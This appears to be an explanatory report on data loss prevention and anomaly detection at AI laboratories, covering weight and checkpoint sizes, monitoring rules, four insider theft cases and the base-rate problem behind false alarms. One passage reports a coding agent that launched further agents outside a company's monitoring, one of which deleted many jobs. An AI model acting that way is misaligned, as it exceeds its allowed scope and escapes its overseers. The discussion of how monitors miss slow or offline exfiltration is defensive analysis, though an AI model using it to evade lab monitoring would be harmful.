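# Data loss prevention and insider anomaly detection in machine learning research environments

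## What laboratories protect, and what normal research traffic looks like

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects files and transfers, and logs, warns about or blocks those that break a rule. It originated in ordinary office work. *Data Loss Prevention* (Liu and Kuhn, 2010), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes a typical enterprise that handles millions of emails and moves thousands of files a day. Behavioural anomaly detection, a newer method used alongside DLP, scores a person's activity by how far it departs from their own past behaviour or from that of similar colleagues.

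Organisations use data loss prevention and insider anomaly detection against theft by insiders, who already have valid logins. This problem is awkward for AI laboratories because a file that cost $100 million or more to produce can fit on a single hard drive, and researchers move files of that size as part of their work.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is an employee, contractor or other person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems. Many insiders are not on the payroll. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, learned that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors (outside firms whose workers rate and annotate model outputs) had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. They used the models outside their assigned work but took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters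 off*. Roughly 50,000 people worked for such vendors, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is, and only the vendors had vetted them.

People disagree about how broadly to define insiders. In the debate around *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, one writer thought it "a big stretch" to include the staff of cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. Either way, a laboratory can install monitoring software on its own employees' laptops but not on those of Amazon's employees.

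Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) classifies insiders by their access to the systems that process model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request it for a limited time, while a basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access. The term "sophisticated" is misleading because the classification doesn't depend on skill. A brilliant programmer on the billing team is a basic insider, while a new research engineer who can request temporary access is a sophisticated one.

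The distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders matters because Anthropic's security standard for its more capable models, AI Safety Level 3, covers only basic insiders. The company excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the standard addresses the risk of large numbers of people getting unguarded help with weapons. It argues that this is more likely to result from a trick that defeats a model's safeguards than from theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model do not change the risk much. The exclusion still stood as of August 2026, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic believes no frontier developer can yet defend against sophisticated insiders.

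This argument is reasonable for mass misuse, but it does little to address the risk that a researcher will leave for a competitor with a copy of the weights, because the people best placed to do that are sophisticated insiders. Anthropic plans to go further when AI can automate AI research, by logging all critical development activity and having AI search the logs for, among other things, concerning behaviour by insiders.

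### What there is to take

Laboratories protect model weights, checkpoints, training data, code and algorithmic insights. These assets differ enormously in size, and an asset's size determines much of what monitoring can do.

Most security plans prioritise model weights because whoever has them can run the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture (the structure of the network before training), which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards and monitoring, which is Anthropic's main reason for focusing on weights.

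The size of the file is easy to estimate. Developers commonly store each parameter, one learned number, in 16 bits, or two bytes. For a model with one trillion parameters:

10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

A checkpoint, a saved copy of a model during training, is bigger. To resume training, the software needs the state of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights at each step. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on saving such copies efficiently, gives the breakdown for Adam, a widely used optimiser. Besides the two-byte weights, Adam keeps a more precise copy of every weight and two running averages, at four bytes each:

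10¹² parameters × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 14 terabytes

That is seven times the size of the weights alone, and *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same factor as a minimum. Engineers cannot save space by leaving out the optimiser state, because training will not restart successfully without it (*DataStates-LLM*, 2026). A thief who wants only to run the model needs just the weights, which take up 2 of the 14 terabytes.

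Real files can be much smaller, however, than the conventional two bytes per parameter would suggest. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Willison (2026), in *27th July 2026*, gives the actual download as 1.56 terabytes. That is a little over half a byte per parameter, so Moonshot must store most parameters in far fewer than 16 bits. Anyone who sets a volume limit from a parameter count should allow for this.

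Model weights are among the easiest digital assets to guard. A laboratory can keep them in one place, and RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the whole file. The October 2024 entry on Anthropic's page of scaling policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes a plan to give researchers tools that work without direct access to weights. The file's size also helps, and Anthropic's caps on outbound traffic rely on it, because copying terabytes takes time and leaves a trace.

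Training data can be just as large, at a rumoured 10 terabytes or more for GPT-4, but RAND considers it less fully under a laboratory's control because so much of it comes from public sources or commercial sellers. Code is far smaller, and even a complete custom training pipeline may be only tens of thousands of lines, or a few megabytes of text.

Algorithmic insights can be far smaller than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It covers ways to train a base model, improve it afterwards and run it cheaply. Some insights are large engineering systems, but others fit in a few sentences. A 500-character description in plain English takes up 500 bytes, one four-billionth the size of the 2-terabyte weight file.

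An insight often exists in several forms at once. A training recipe may be in a code repository, an internal document and the memories of the people who devised it, so restricting access to one copy leaves the others within reach. Many people also need to know such things to do their jobs. A basic insider without access to the weights may know the next model's architecture in detail, so Anthropic's distinction is a poor guide to who could leak an insight.

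Whether stolen weights or stolen insights do more damage depends on the thief. Weights can be used immediately, but they give the thief only one model, which becomes outdated. An insight is useless to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but a well-equipped competitor can use it in every model it trains from then on. For that reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. They also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. File monitoring cannot detect an overheard phone call, and the experts at their workshop thought one could be enough to leak even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models.

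### How the monitoring works

DLP software can examine data in three states, which IBM's *What is data loss prevention (DLP)?* calls at rest, in motion and in use. Data at rest sits in storage, such as a cloud drive or an archive. Data in motion is crossing a network. Data in use is whatever someone is opening, editing or processing. To monitor data in use, the software usually runs on the laptop itself, where it can detect a copy to a USB stick or an upload through the browser.

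In each place the software can apply three sorts of test:

- Patterns in the content. CyberDefenders' *What is Data Loss Prevention (DLP)?* gives credit card numbers and specific internal terms as typical targets. A laboratory might add the code name of an unreleased model.
- Fingerprints of known files. The software computes a short code from each sensitive file in advance, then checks whether a file on the move produces the same code. Design documents and configuration files suit this test.
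- Rules on volume or destination. A rule might block any upload to a personal cloud account, or any transfer above 100 gigabytes to an address outside the company. For weights this is the obvious test, because there is so much to move.

All three require someone to define forbidden transfers in advance. Behavioural anomaly detection instead compares new activity with a baseline, which is a record of normal activity. Suppose an engineer has copied between 5 and 20 terabytes every working day for three months, always from the storage of the same two projects. Another 15 terabytes from those projects gets a low anomaly score. The same amount from a third project that nobody on the engineer's team has ever opened gets a high score, although a rule based only on volume would treat both transfers the same.

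A new employee has no history to compare against, so the software can use a peer group of staff who do similar work. Either way, it produces a score, and someone has to choose how high that score must be before an investigator is alerted. A high score is weak evidence on its own, since a change of project can cause one as easily as a theft can. Anthropic listed central logging with automated anomaly detection among its controls in its February 2026 risk report, but did not publish how the scoring works or how often it is right.

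### A researcher's ordinary day

Laboratories publish very little about their internal traffic, so this example of an ordinary day combines published file sizes with common practice. It follows a hypothetical researcher who improves models after their main training run, at a laboratory whose current model has a trillion parameters.

A researcher first copies a dataset of, say, 3 terabytes from company storage to the cluster where her experiments run. To find out why the model got worse at some task partway through training, she then copies two full checkpoints, 28 terabytes in total, to a second cluster that has free processors. If the two clusters belong to different cloud companies, the second copy is egress, data leaving a protected environment for somewhere outside it, even though the laboratory pays for both clusters.

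Before lunch she downloads Kimi K3 to compare it with her own model. This transfers another 1.56 terabytes, inbound this time. The files are like any other model weights, except that they are publicly available.

Her experiments also send their logs to an outside service that charts training progress. At a few megabytes, the logs are far smaller than the checkpoints and are the smallest transfer of the day, but they may well contain an algorithmic insight because they record the settings (hyperparameters) of each run. Anthropic's 2024 plans list hyperparameters and training techniques among the sensitive data that need per-role permissions.

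In the afternoon the researcher packages results for a partner. Laboratories do this routinely. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic was assembling transcripts of model behaviour to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Models may also run on someone else's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests of Claude inside a third party's evaluation environment.

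By evening she has moved about 33 terabytes, all for her job. Copying her laboratory's model weights alone would have added another 2 terabytes.

A researcher may not have typed every command herself. Coding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, now do part of the work at her request. ai.rud.is describes a case at Anthropic where an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. When an agent works under a researcher's account, the logs can record its actions as hers, including ones she never saw.

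### Measuring whether alerts are right

Three figures measure how well a monitor distinguishes days like hers from a theft. Suppose staff make 1,000 transfers in a week, 10 of which are violations. The monitor raises 50 alerts, 8 for violations and 42 for harmless work.

| Measure | What it is | In this week |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real violations that raise an alert | 8 of 10, or 80% |
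| Precision | Share of alerts that are real violations | 8 of 50, or 16% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless events that raise an alert | 42 of 990, or about 4% |

The last two are easy to confuse, and a vendor can make the same product sound good or bad by choosing which one to report. A monitor with a false positive rate of 4% leaves 96% of harmless transfers unflagged, but five out of every six alerts the investigator opens that week are false alarms.

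## What known insider cases show about the signs to look for

A laboratory has to know what a real theft looks like to estimate recall, but few thefts are public. Court papers or official statements describe four recent cases at American technology companies in enough detail to reconstruct them. A jury has convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Prosecutors have charged three people over secrets about Google's Tensor phone chip, and in a separate case have charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over a hidden recorder. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has sued Xuechen Li, a former researcher. The accounts of these last three cases are allegations.

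Press coverage tends to mix insider cases with foreign espionage in general. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) mentions "the Nvidia affair" alongside the OpenAI recorder and a Russian charged with stalking staff of the software company Palantir. This grouping does not show that Nvidia's own staff copied anything, so the affair is not evidence of how insiders behave.

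### Ding: a year of small uploads

Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between about May 2022 and April 2023. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. The documents described the data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models: its custom AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics processors, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

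Averaged over the year, 2,000 pages is five or six pages a day. As plain text, at about 3,000 characters a page, they total 6 megabytes, about the size of the experiment logs a researcher might send to an outside service in one day. Documents with diagrams would be larger, but still thousands of times smaller than a large checkpoint. A volume limit would not have helped. A rule about destinations might have worked, but only if it distinguished one Google Cloud account from another, because Google's engineers presumably send data to Google Cloud all the time.

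Around June 2022, about a month after the uploads began, Ding was also discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive, while Google still employed him. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. The evidence of these activities was held by investors and officials in China, so a monitor on Google's network would have had no record of it.

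The uploads stopped in April 2023. That December, less than two weeks before he resigned from Google, Ding downloaded the documents to his own computer. This download would not have shown up as a transfer out of Google's internal network, because the documents were already in his personal account.

That gap is a problem for companies that review employees' activity only when they resign. A review of Ding's last 90 days would have found none of the uploads. Google would have needed about 19 months of logs, and a reason to search that far back, to find the first one. The Justice Department praises Google's cooperation with the FBI but does not explain what first exposed Ding, which is what designers of monitoring would most want to know.

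A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024. A new indictment in February 2025 charged him with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. After an 11-day trial in January 2026, the jury convicted him on all 14. The FBI calls this the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI. Ding faced up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count. The judge ruled that he could stay out of custody until sentencing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

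### The Tensor chip: detected after hundreds of files

Google's monitoring caught someone in 2023. In February 2026, a grand jury indicted Samaneh Ghandali, a former Google hardware engineer, her sister Soroor, a former Google intern, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports 14 felony counts and adds that Khosravi had applied to Google several times unsuccessfully. He worked at another technology company, and both sisters later joined a third company.

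The Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* gives the fullest public account of the charges. While at Google, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly sent hundreds of files to an outside communications platform, into channels named after the three defendants. Prosecutors accuse her sister of doing the same with numerous other files. They say copies then went to personal devices and to work devices at the other two companies. The secrets concerned processor security and cryptography rather than AI, but the method would work equally well for an AI laboratory's design documents.

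Google's internal security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and Google revoked her access in August 2023. The department does not date her first transfer, so its account doesn't show how long detection took. It also doesn't mention anyone detecting Soroor Ghandali's transfers, or either of the other two companies detecting any transfers.

August 2023 was only four months after Ding's last upload, at the same company. Ghandali allegedly sent files to a third-party platform, whereas Ding uploaded his to Google's own cloud. This may be why Google's systems flagged her and apparently not him, but that is a guess, because neither of the department's statements describes the rules that Google's software applied. Hundreds of files may also have stood out regardless of where they went.

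The alleged theft continued after it was detected. Ghandali signed an affidavit stating that she had shared nothing confidential outside Google. She and Khosravi then looked up how to delete communications, and kept opening the Google files already stored on their personal devices. Over the following months they allegedly photographed hundreds of screens showing information from Google and from Khosravi's employer. The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, Ghandali took about 24 photographs of his work screen.

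Photographing a screen transfers no file, so data loss prevention software has nothing to inspect. The employer's logs may still record that someone opened the documents, and a detector could flag an employee who opens many more than usual. It would probably not flag 24 pages in one evening, which is an ordinary amount to read. Cutting off Ghandali's account at Google also did not affect her husband's account at another company.

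The indictment came two and a half years after Google revoked her access. The charges are conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction, which carries the longest maximum sentence at 20 years. The three defendants first appeared in court in February 2026 and are presumed innocent.

### Li: found in the logs 17 days later

The case of Xuechen Li is the most useful of the four for a designer because xAI's *Complaint* (2025) gives dates for nearly every step. The company filed it in a federal court in California on 28 August 2025. Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped develop and train Grok and had access to components across all of the company's technology.

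| Date in 2025 | What happened, according to xAI |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Li receives more than $4.7 million from selling xAI shares |
| 25 July | Li receives another $2.2 million and, the same day, copies confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage |
| 28 July | Li resigns, having already accepted a job at OpenAI |
| 1 August | On his last day, Li signs a certificate that he has returned all company material |
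| 11 August | xAI finds the copying in a routine review of security logs and sends Li a demand letter |
| 14 and 15 August | Li meets xAI with his lawyer and admits taking the files, orally and in a handwritten statement |
| 19 August | Li's planned first day at OpenAI |

xAI had security software designed to detect and prevent exactly this sort of copying. The software evidently recorded the transfer without stopping it, and the records then waited 17 days for a reader. By that time Li had been gone for ten days.

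An analyst who checked the logs every working day could have opened the log from Friday, 25 July on the morning of Monday, 28 July, the day Li resigned. Even that late, the check would have been very useful. Li worked until the Friday of that week, so xAI could have questioned him and kept his laptop while he was still an employee.

The delay limited what xAI could find out. On 18 August Li agreed to let investigators copy his devices and accounts. xAI then found that the password for the most important account had changed on 11 August, the day of its letter, and Li's lawyer told the company that Li did not remember the new one. More than three weeks after the files were copied, xAI could not open the account to see what was in it or where the files had gone next.

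Li also allegedly disguised the files before uploading them and deleted records from his laptop. xAI found the copying anyway, presumably because its security software kept its logs where he could not reach them.

The complaint gives only xAI's side, and xAI has a reason to overstate its security, because under US law a company can claim a trade secret only if it took reasonable measures to protect it. To show that it did, xAI lists staff training, background checks, encrypted devices and two recognised security standards. None of these measures is aimed at a trusted engineer who copies files he is allowed to open.

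The first complaint describes what Li took only vaguely, as "cutting-edge AI technologies". According to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, a law firm's commentary, xAI later alleged in a separate suit against OpenAI that Li uploaded all of Grok's source code to personal accounts on two commercial services and then opened those accounts from OpenAI's network. xAI also accuses a second former employee, named Fraiture, of copying infrastructure code by a direct wireless transfer between devices. Such a transfer need not cross the company's network, so only software on the laptop could record it.

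A judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and dismissed an amended version later in the year, ruling that xAI had presented routine parts of hiring as an attempt to obtain secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. The rulings concern OpenAI's conduct and do not settle whether Li copied the files.

### Alfozan: a recorder behind a television

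In the fourth case, the first sign anyone found was a recording device. OpenAI staff discovered it on 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives use for leadership meetings. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), OpenAI used its own AI models to identify the device and where it had come from, and concluded that a particular employee had planted it a few days earlier. A hidden camera then filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer on the product team since July 2025, apparently checking it. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October.

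OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox, a commercial storage service, and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). Both statements can be true, because a company has many confidential documents other than weights, code and customer data.

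OpenAI has an AI tool that answers employees' questions from internal documents. The most interesting allegation for monitoring is that Alfozan used it to find documentation about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. The allegation appears in a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a republished Reuters report. A member of the Saudi royal family was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture at the time.

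These queries are a few dozen words each and could have been made without moving any file out of the company. A product engineer rarely needs to know which colleagues will meet a foreign minister, so a detector that compared his questions with those of his peers might have scored them as odd. It would also have needed permission to read what staff ask, which is more intrusive than counting bytes. OpenAI's public account of how it identified Alfozan begins with the device, and the company does not say the queries played any part. The queries alone would not prove much, because an engineer who hopes to do business in Saudi Arabia might ask the same things. Prosecutors have left open whether he meant to help a foreign government or to improve his own business prospects.

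His travel plans show how a sign that looks suspicious for the average traveller can weaken when compared with the person's own habits. Prosecutors pointed to a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia as evidence that he might flee. His lawyers replied that 96 of the 138 airline bookings in his email since January 2021, or 70%, were one-way, according to Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026).

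OpenAI did not have access to some of the other evidence. The FBI says someone used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask about installing and hiding a recording device. Security staff also found a second recorder, in a bag he had left in another room with his wallet and identity card.

Alfozan is charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. The complaint does not allege spying, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) notes, although prosecutors wrote in October that more serious charges might follow. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first held Alfozan as a flight risk, then on 24 November granted him release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted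 bail in alleged spying case*. The defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft. Prosecutors answered that their investigation was not complete, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Alfozan entered no plea at his first court appearance and is presumed innocent.

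### The signs, and how far to trust them

The table counts the Tensor indictment as one case, although it has three defendants. "File monitoring" here means software that records or inspects how staff open, copy and upload files.

| Sign | Cases out of four | Could file monitoring have seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside one's project | None clearly. Alfozan's alleged queries come closest | Yes, if it knows who works on which project |
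| Copying to personal accounts or other outside storage | Four: proved for Ding, alleged for the Tensor defendants, Li and Alfozan | Yes, for uploads from work devices, and it did so for Samaneh Ghandali and Li |
| A new job or outside venture | Two clearly (Ding and Li). The Ghandali sisters later changed employers, and Alfozan was allegedly the target of recruitment | No |
| Searches unrelated to one's role | One (Alfozan, alleged) | No, but logs of the internal AI tool could have |
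| Photographing screens or recording conversations | Two (the Tensor defendants and Alfozan, both alleged) | No, except that it may record which documents were open |

Surprisingly, the first row is empty because nothing in the public accounts clearly shows thieves opening projects outside their own work. Li had legitimate access to nearly everything. At OpenAI, too, anyone who could open the main code store could see details of unrelated projects, according to former employees. Where permissions are that broad, a thief has little need to go into other projects. Some of these people may also have done so, and prosecutors may have left it out because the crime is taking the files and how the person reached them is a minor detail.

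Copying to outside storage is the most common sign, and monitoring software is well suited to detecting it. This is what the software recorded in the two cases it is known to have detected. But many honest employees also upload files to outside services, and the four cases provide no information about how many. If thousands do, most alarms can be false even if every thief copies files this way.

A new job is a weak warning sign because the employer often learns of it too late. Li had accepted OpenAI's offer before he resigned, and Ding ran a company for months while Google employed him. Studies of departing staff can measure how often they take files, but in these two cases the copying came before the employer received a resignation.

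Stolen files may also leave traces at the next employer. Google's documents allegedly ended up on work devices at two other companies, and Li allegedly opened his personal accounts from OpenAI's network. A laboratory that monitors only outgoing data will miss evidence that a new recruit has brought in a rival's secrets.

The larger problem with the table is that it includes only insiders who were caught, so it overrepresents methods that are easier to detect. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 insiders steal from laboratories, ten by uploading files and ten by photographing screens or memorizing ideas. If companies catch four of the uploaders and one of the others, 80% of the known thieves will have uploaded files, although only 50% of all the thieves did. A laboratory that bases its monitoring on the public record will get better at detecting the methods that companies already detect.

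Even when a company catches an insider, the case may not become public. xAI says that it held off suing Li while he appeared to be cooperating, and sued only when it concluded that he was withholding passwords. If he had handed them over, the best-documented case of the four might have ended in a private settlement. Companies have good reason to prefer settling privately, since a lawsuit publicizes their security failure.

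The sample is narrow in other ways. All four cases are in federal courts in Northern California, and two concern Google. The accused allegedly took or sought documents, code and conversations, and model weights do not appear in the published accounts of the thefts. All of the accused were regular employees except one intern, although laboratories also give access to thousands of contractors. None of the accused is alleged to have been hired under a false name. However, Anthropic reports in a filing for its stock market listing, quoted by Constantin, that applicants with false identities have targeted it and that it expects more.

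## Why ordinary data loss prevention tools flood research teams with false alarms

Copying files to outside storage was the most common sign in the known cases, but honest researchers also do it every day. A data loss prevention rule works well only if honest staff rarely do what it forbids. People in an AI laboratory routinely move terabytes, run jobs at three in the morning and send data to another company's servers, which hardly anyone in an accounts department does.

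Most of the resulting alerts are not software errors. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, describe what security analysts call a benign trigger, in which the activity matches the rule exactly but has a legitimate reason. They distinguish this from a strict false alarm, in which nothing relevant to security happened. Both are false positives and take up an investigator's time. A better-written rule can prevent a strict false alarm, but to dismiss a benign trigger, someone has to know what the researcher is working on.

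### How each kind of rule fails

Volume rules, which flag transfers above a set size, raise false alarms when researchers copy checkpoints. Suppose a laboratory sets a limit of 100 gigabytes on any transfer to an address outside the company. A full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is 14 terabytes, or 140 times the limit, so a researcher who copies two of them to a rented cluster triggers two false alarms. Raising the limit to 30 terabytes would prevent these alarms, but a thief could then copy the weights alone, which take up only 2 terabytes, without an alert. No size limit can flag the theft and still allow the checkpoint copy, because the checkpoint is larger. Volume rules also miss small thefts such as Ding's.

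Content patterns have a different weakness: they find nothing in the most valuable files. Apart from short labels for the parts of the model, a weight file is a long array of numbers in binary form, so a rule that searches for credit card numbers or a code name lets a stolen copy through. The same rules fire constantly on training data because text from the web is full of phone numbers, addresses and strings of digits that look like card numbers. A single 3-terabyte dataset could match a personal-data rule thousands of times.

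Matches can also occur by chance. There are 256⁵, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of five bytes, and a five-letter code name is one of them. If the bytes in a 2-terabyte weight file were random, which is only roughly true, the name would appear about twice on average.

Ordinary companies have the same trouble with rules that ignore context. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sells a type of table whose name includes "drop table", which is also a database command that deletes data. Every sale set off a database attack alarm. The analysts could not turn the rule off because they still needed it to detect real attacks.

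A fingerprint identifies one exact file, and changing a single number out of a trillion gives a different code. This works for a finished design document, but during training the optimiser keeps adjusting the weights, so every checkpoint is a new file that matches nothing on the list until the software registers it. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour produces 2,160 of them in 90 days, and any of them could be copied before it is registered. Outdated fingerprints therefore cause missed thefts rather than false alarms.

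Flagging every file in a format used for model weights causes false alarms, because public models come in the same formats as secret ones. A researcher who copies Kimi K3 from one cluster to another would set off the same alert as someone copying the laboratory's own model. Because a published file stays the same, the security team can reduce these alarms by registering fingerprints of public models and exempting exact copies.

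Research teams use many outside services, so rules that flag data sent to unfamiliar destinations raise false alarms. In a single day, such a rule could flag transfers to a second cloud company, a charting service and an evaluation partner.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with security alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a computing centre in Illinois with more than 17,000 users. One of the centre's rules flags outside website names hosted on its own machines, which can mean that an intruder has taken over a machine. Joint projects with other organisations look the same, and they set off most of the 1.4 million harmless alerts that this rule produced between December 2020 and July 2022.

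A list of approved services is the natural way to reduce false alarms, but a list that approves whole services rather than particular accounts would have let Ding's uploads through.

Time-of-day rules flag work at night as suspicious, but training runs last for weeks and researchers queue jobs to run overnight. Suppose a script copies results to a second cluster every four hours, starting at midnight. Three of its six daily copies fall outside the hours of 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., so it raises about 90 alerts a month. AI agents working overnight under a person's account would add more. The same rules miss a thief who copies files during the day. Location doesn't help much either. NCSA's researchers legitimately log in from other countries, which made it hard for the centre to write useful alerts for stolen accounts.

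Behavioural anomaly detection does not need fixed limits, but its baselines become unreliable when the work changes. If 40 people move to a new model on the same Monday, investigators may get 40 alerts about one management decision. New equipment can have the same effect. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a huge amount of unfamiliar network traffic that even the networking team could not explain at first. It came from a newly installed security tool that nobody had mentioned to the analysts.

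Detectors that rely on baselines also miss slow thefts. Once small uploads have gone on for months, they become part of the person's baseline, and the detector gives the next one a low score. Ding's uploads might well have looked normal by the end of the year.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that anomaly detection on networks has deeper problems than poor tuning. Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples. A spam filter works because it is trained on huge numbers of both spam and legitimate messages. An anomaly detector is trained mainly on normal activity and flags everything else, which works only if its model of normal activity is nearly complete. Sommer and Paxson thought this unrealistic for networks, where legitimate traffic varies enormously. They also pointed out that an analyst may need a long time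 to rule out a false alarm, whereas a bad book recommendation does a shop little harm. The detector can show that activity is unusual, but not that it is harmful.

Their paper was about attacks on networks, but examples of insider threats are at least as scarce. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2026) lists scarce data among the particular difficulties of detecting insiders at nuclear facilities. AI laboratories have only a handful of public cases to learn from.

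### The base-rate argument

Even if a laboratory fixed the worst of these rules and cut its false positive rate to half a percent, almost all of its alerts would still be false because theft is so rare.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses a medical test to explain why detectors of rare events can produce mostly false alarms. The test is positive for 99% of people who have a disease and negative for 99% of people who do not. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people to test positive by mistake.

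In a population of one million, 100 people are ill and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 9,999 (1%) also test positive. Only 99 of the 10,098 positive results, just under 1%, are correct. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any detector. Applied to theft, it is:

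P(theft | alert) = P(theft) × P(alert | theft) ÷ [P(theft) × P(alert | theft) + P(harmless) × P(alert | harmless)]

The left-hand side is the precision, P(alert | theft) is the recall and P(alert | harmless) is the false positive rate. Nearly all activity is harmless, so P(harmless) is close to 1 and P(theft) is tiny. The false positive rate therefore matters far more than the recall.

Axelsson then applied the theorem to a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. The installation writes 1,000,000 log records and suffers two intrusions a day, and each intrusion affects ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions.

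If the detector catches both intrusions and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it also raises about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls slightly, to 58%. But if it catches both and the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of its alarms are real. At that point, Axelsson wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". The published anomaly detectors that Axelsson compared had false positive rates at least ten times higher than the 1 in 100,000 this installation needed.

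False alarms are an even bigger problem in detecting insider theft. A hypothetical laboratory with 2,000 staff logs 100,000 data movements every working day, or 50 per person. Its monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate movements. Once a year, an insider steals something in ten movements, and the monitor flags eight of them.

100,000 movements × 0.005 = 500 false alerts a day

500 × 250 working days = 125,000 false alerts a year

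125,008 alerts ÷ 8 real alerts ≈ 15,600

The monitor has a recall of 80%, but only about one alert in 15,600 is real, a precision of 0.006%. Checking 500 alerts at ten minutes each would take 83 hours, more than ten people could do in a working day. Few laboratories will have an alert budget (the number of alerts that investigators can properly examine) that large.

The table shows what happens if one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

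| Change | False alerts a year | Real alerts a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125,000 | 8 | 1 in 15,600 |
| The monitor flags all ten movements | 125,000 | 10 | 1 in 12,500 |
| Ten thefts a year instead of one | 125,000 | 80 | 1 in 1,560 |
| False positive rate of 0.05% | 12,500 | 8 | 1 in 1,560 |
| False positive rate of 1 in 100,000 | 250 | 8 | 1 in 32 |

Detecting every theft would do little to reduce the share of alerts that are false. Stolen data makes up a share of the laboratory's activity 50 times smaller than intrusions did in Axelsson's installation, so the false positive rate that made two-thirds of alarms real there makes only 1 in 32 real here. For half of the alerts to be real, the laboratory would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 3 million.

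One theft a year is a guess, and public cases cannot confirm or refute it because many thefts may stay hidden. But the conclusion does not depend much on the exact number. Even if a laboratory had ten thefts a year, which would be disastrous, more than 99.9% of its alerts would still be false.

A better objection is that the calculation treats every alert as separate, when in practice alerts come in clusters. If all eight genuine alerts arrive in one afternoon, an investigator can treat them as one case about one person. Harmless alerts cluster too, and a single check of an overnight script might explain hundreds of them. An investigator who groups alerts by person and cause has far fewer than 500 cases to review each day.

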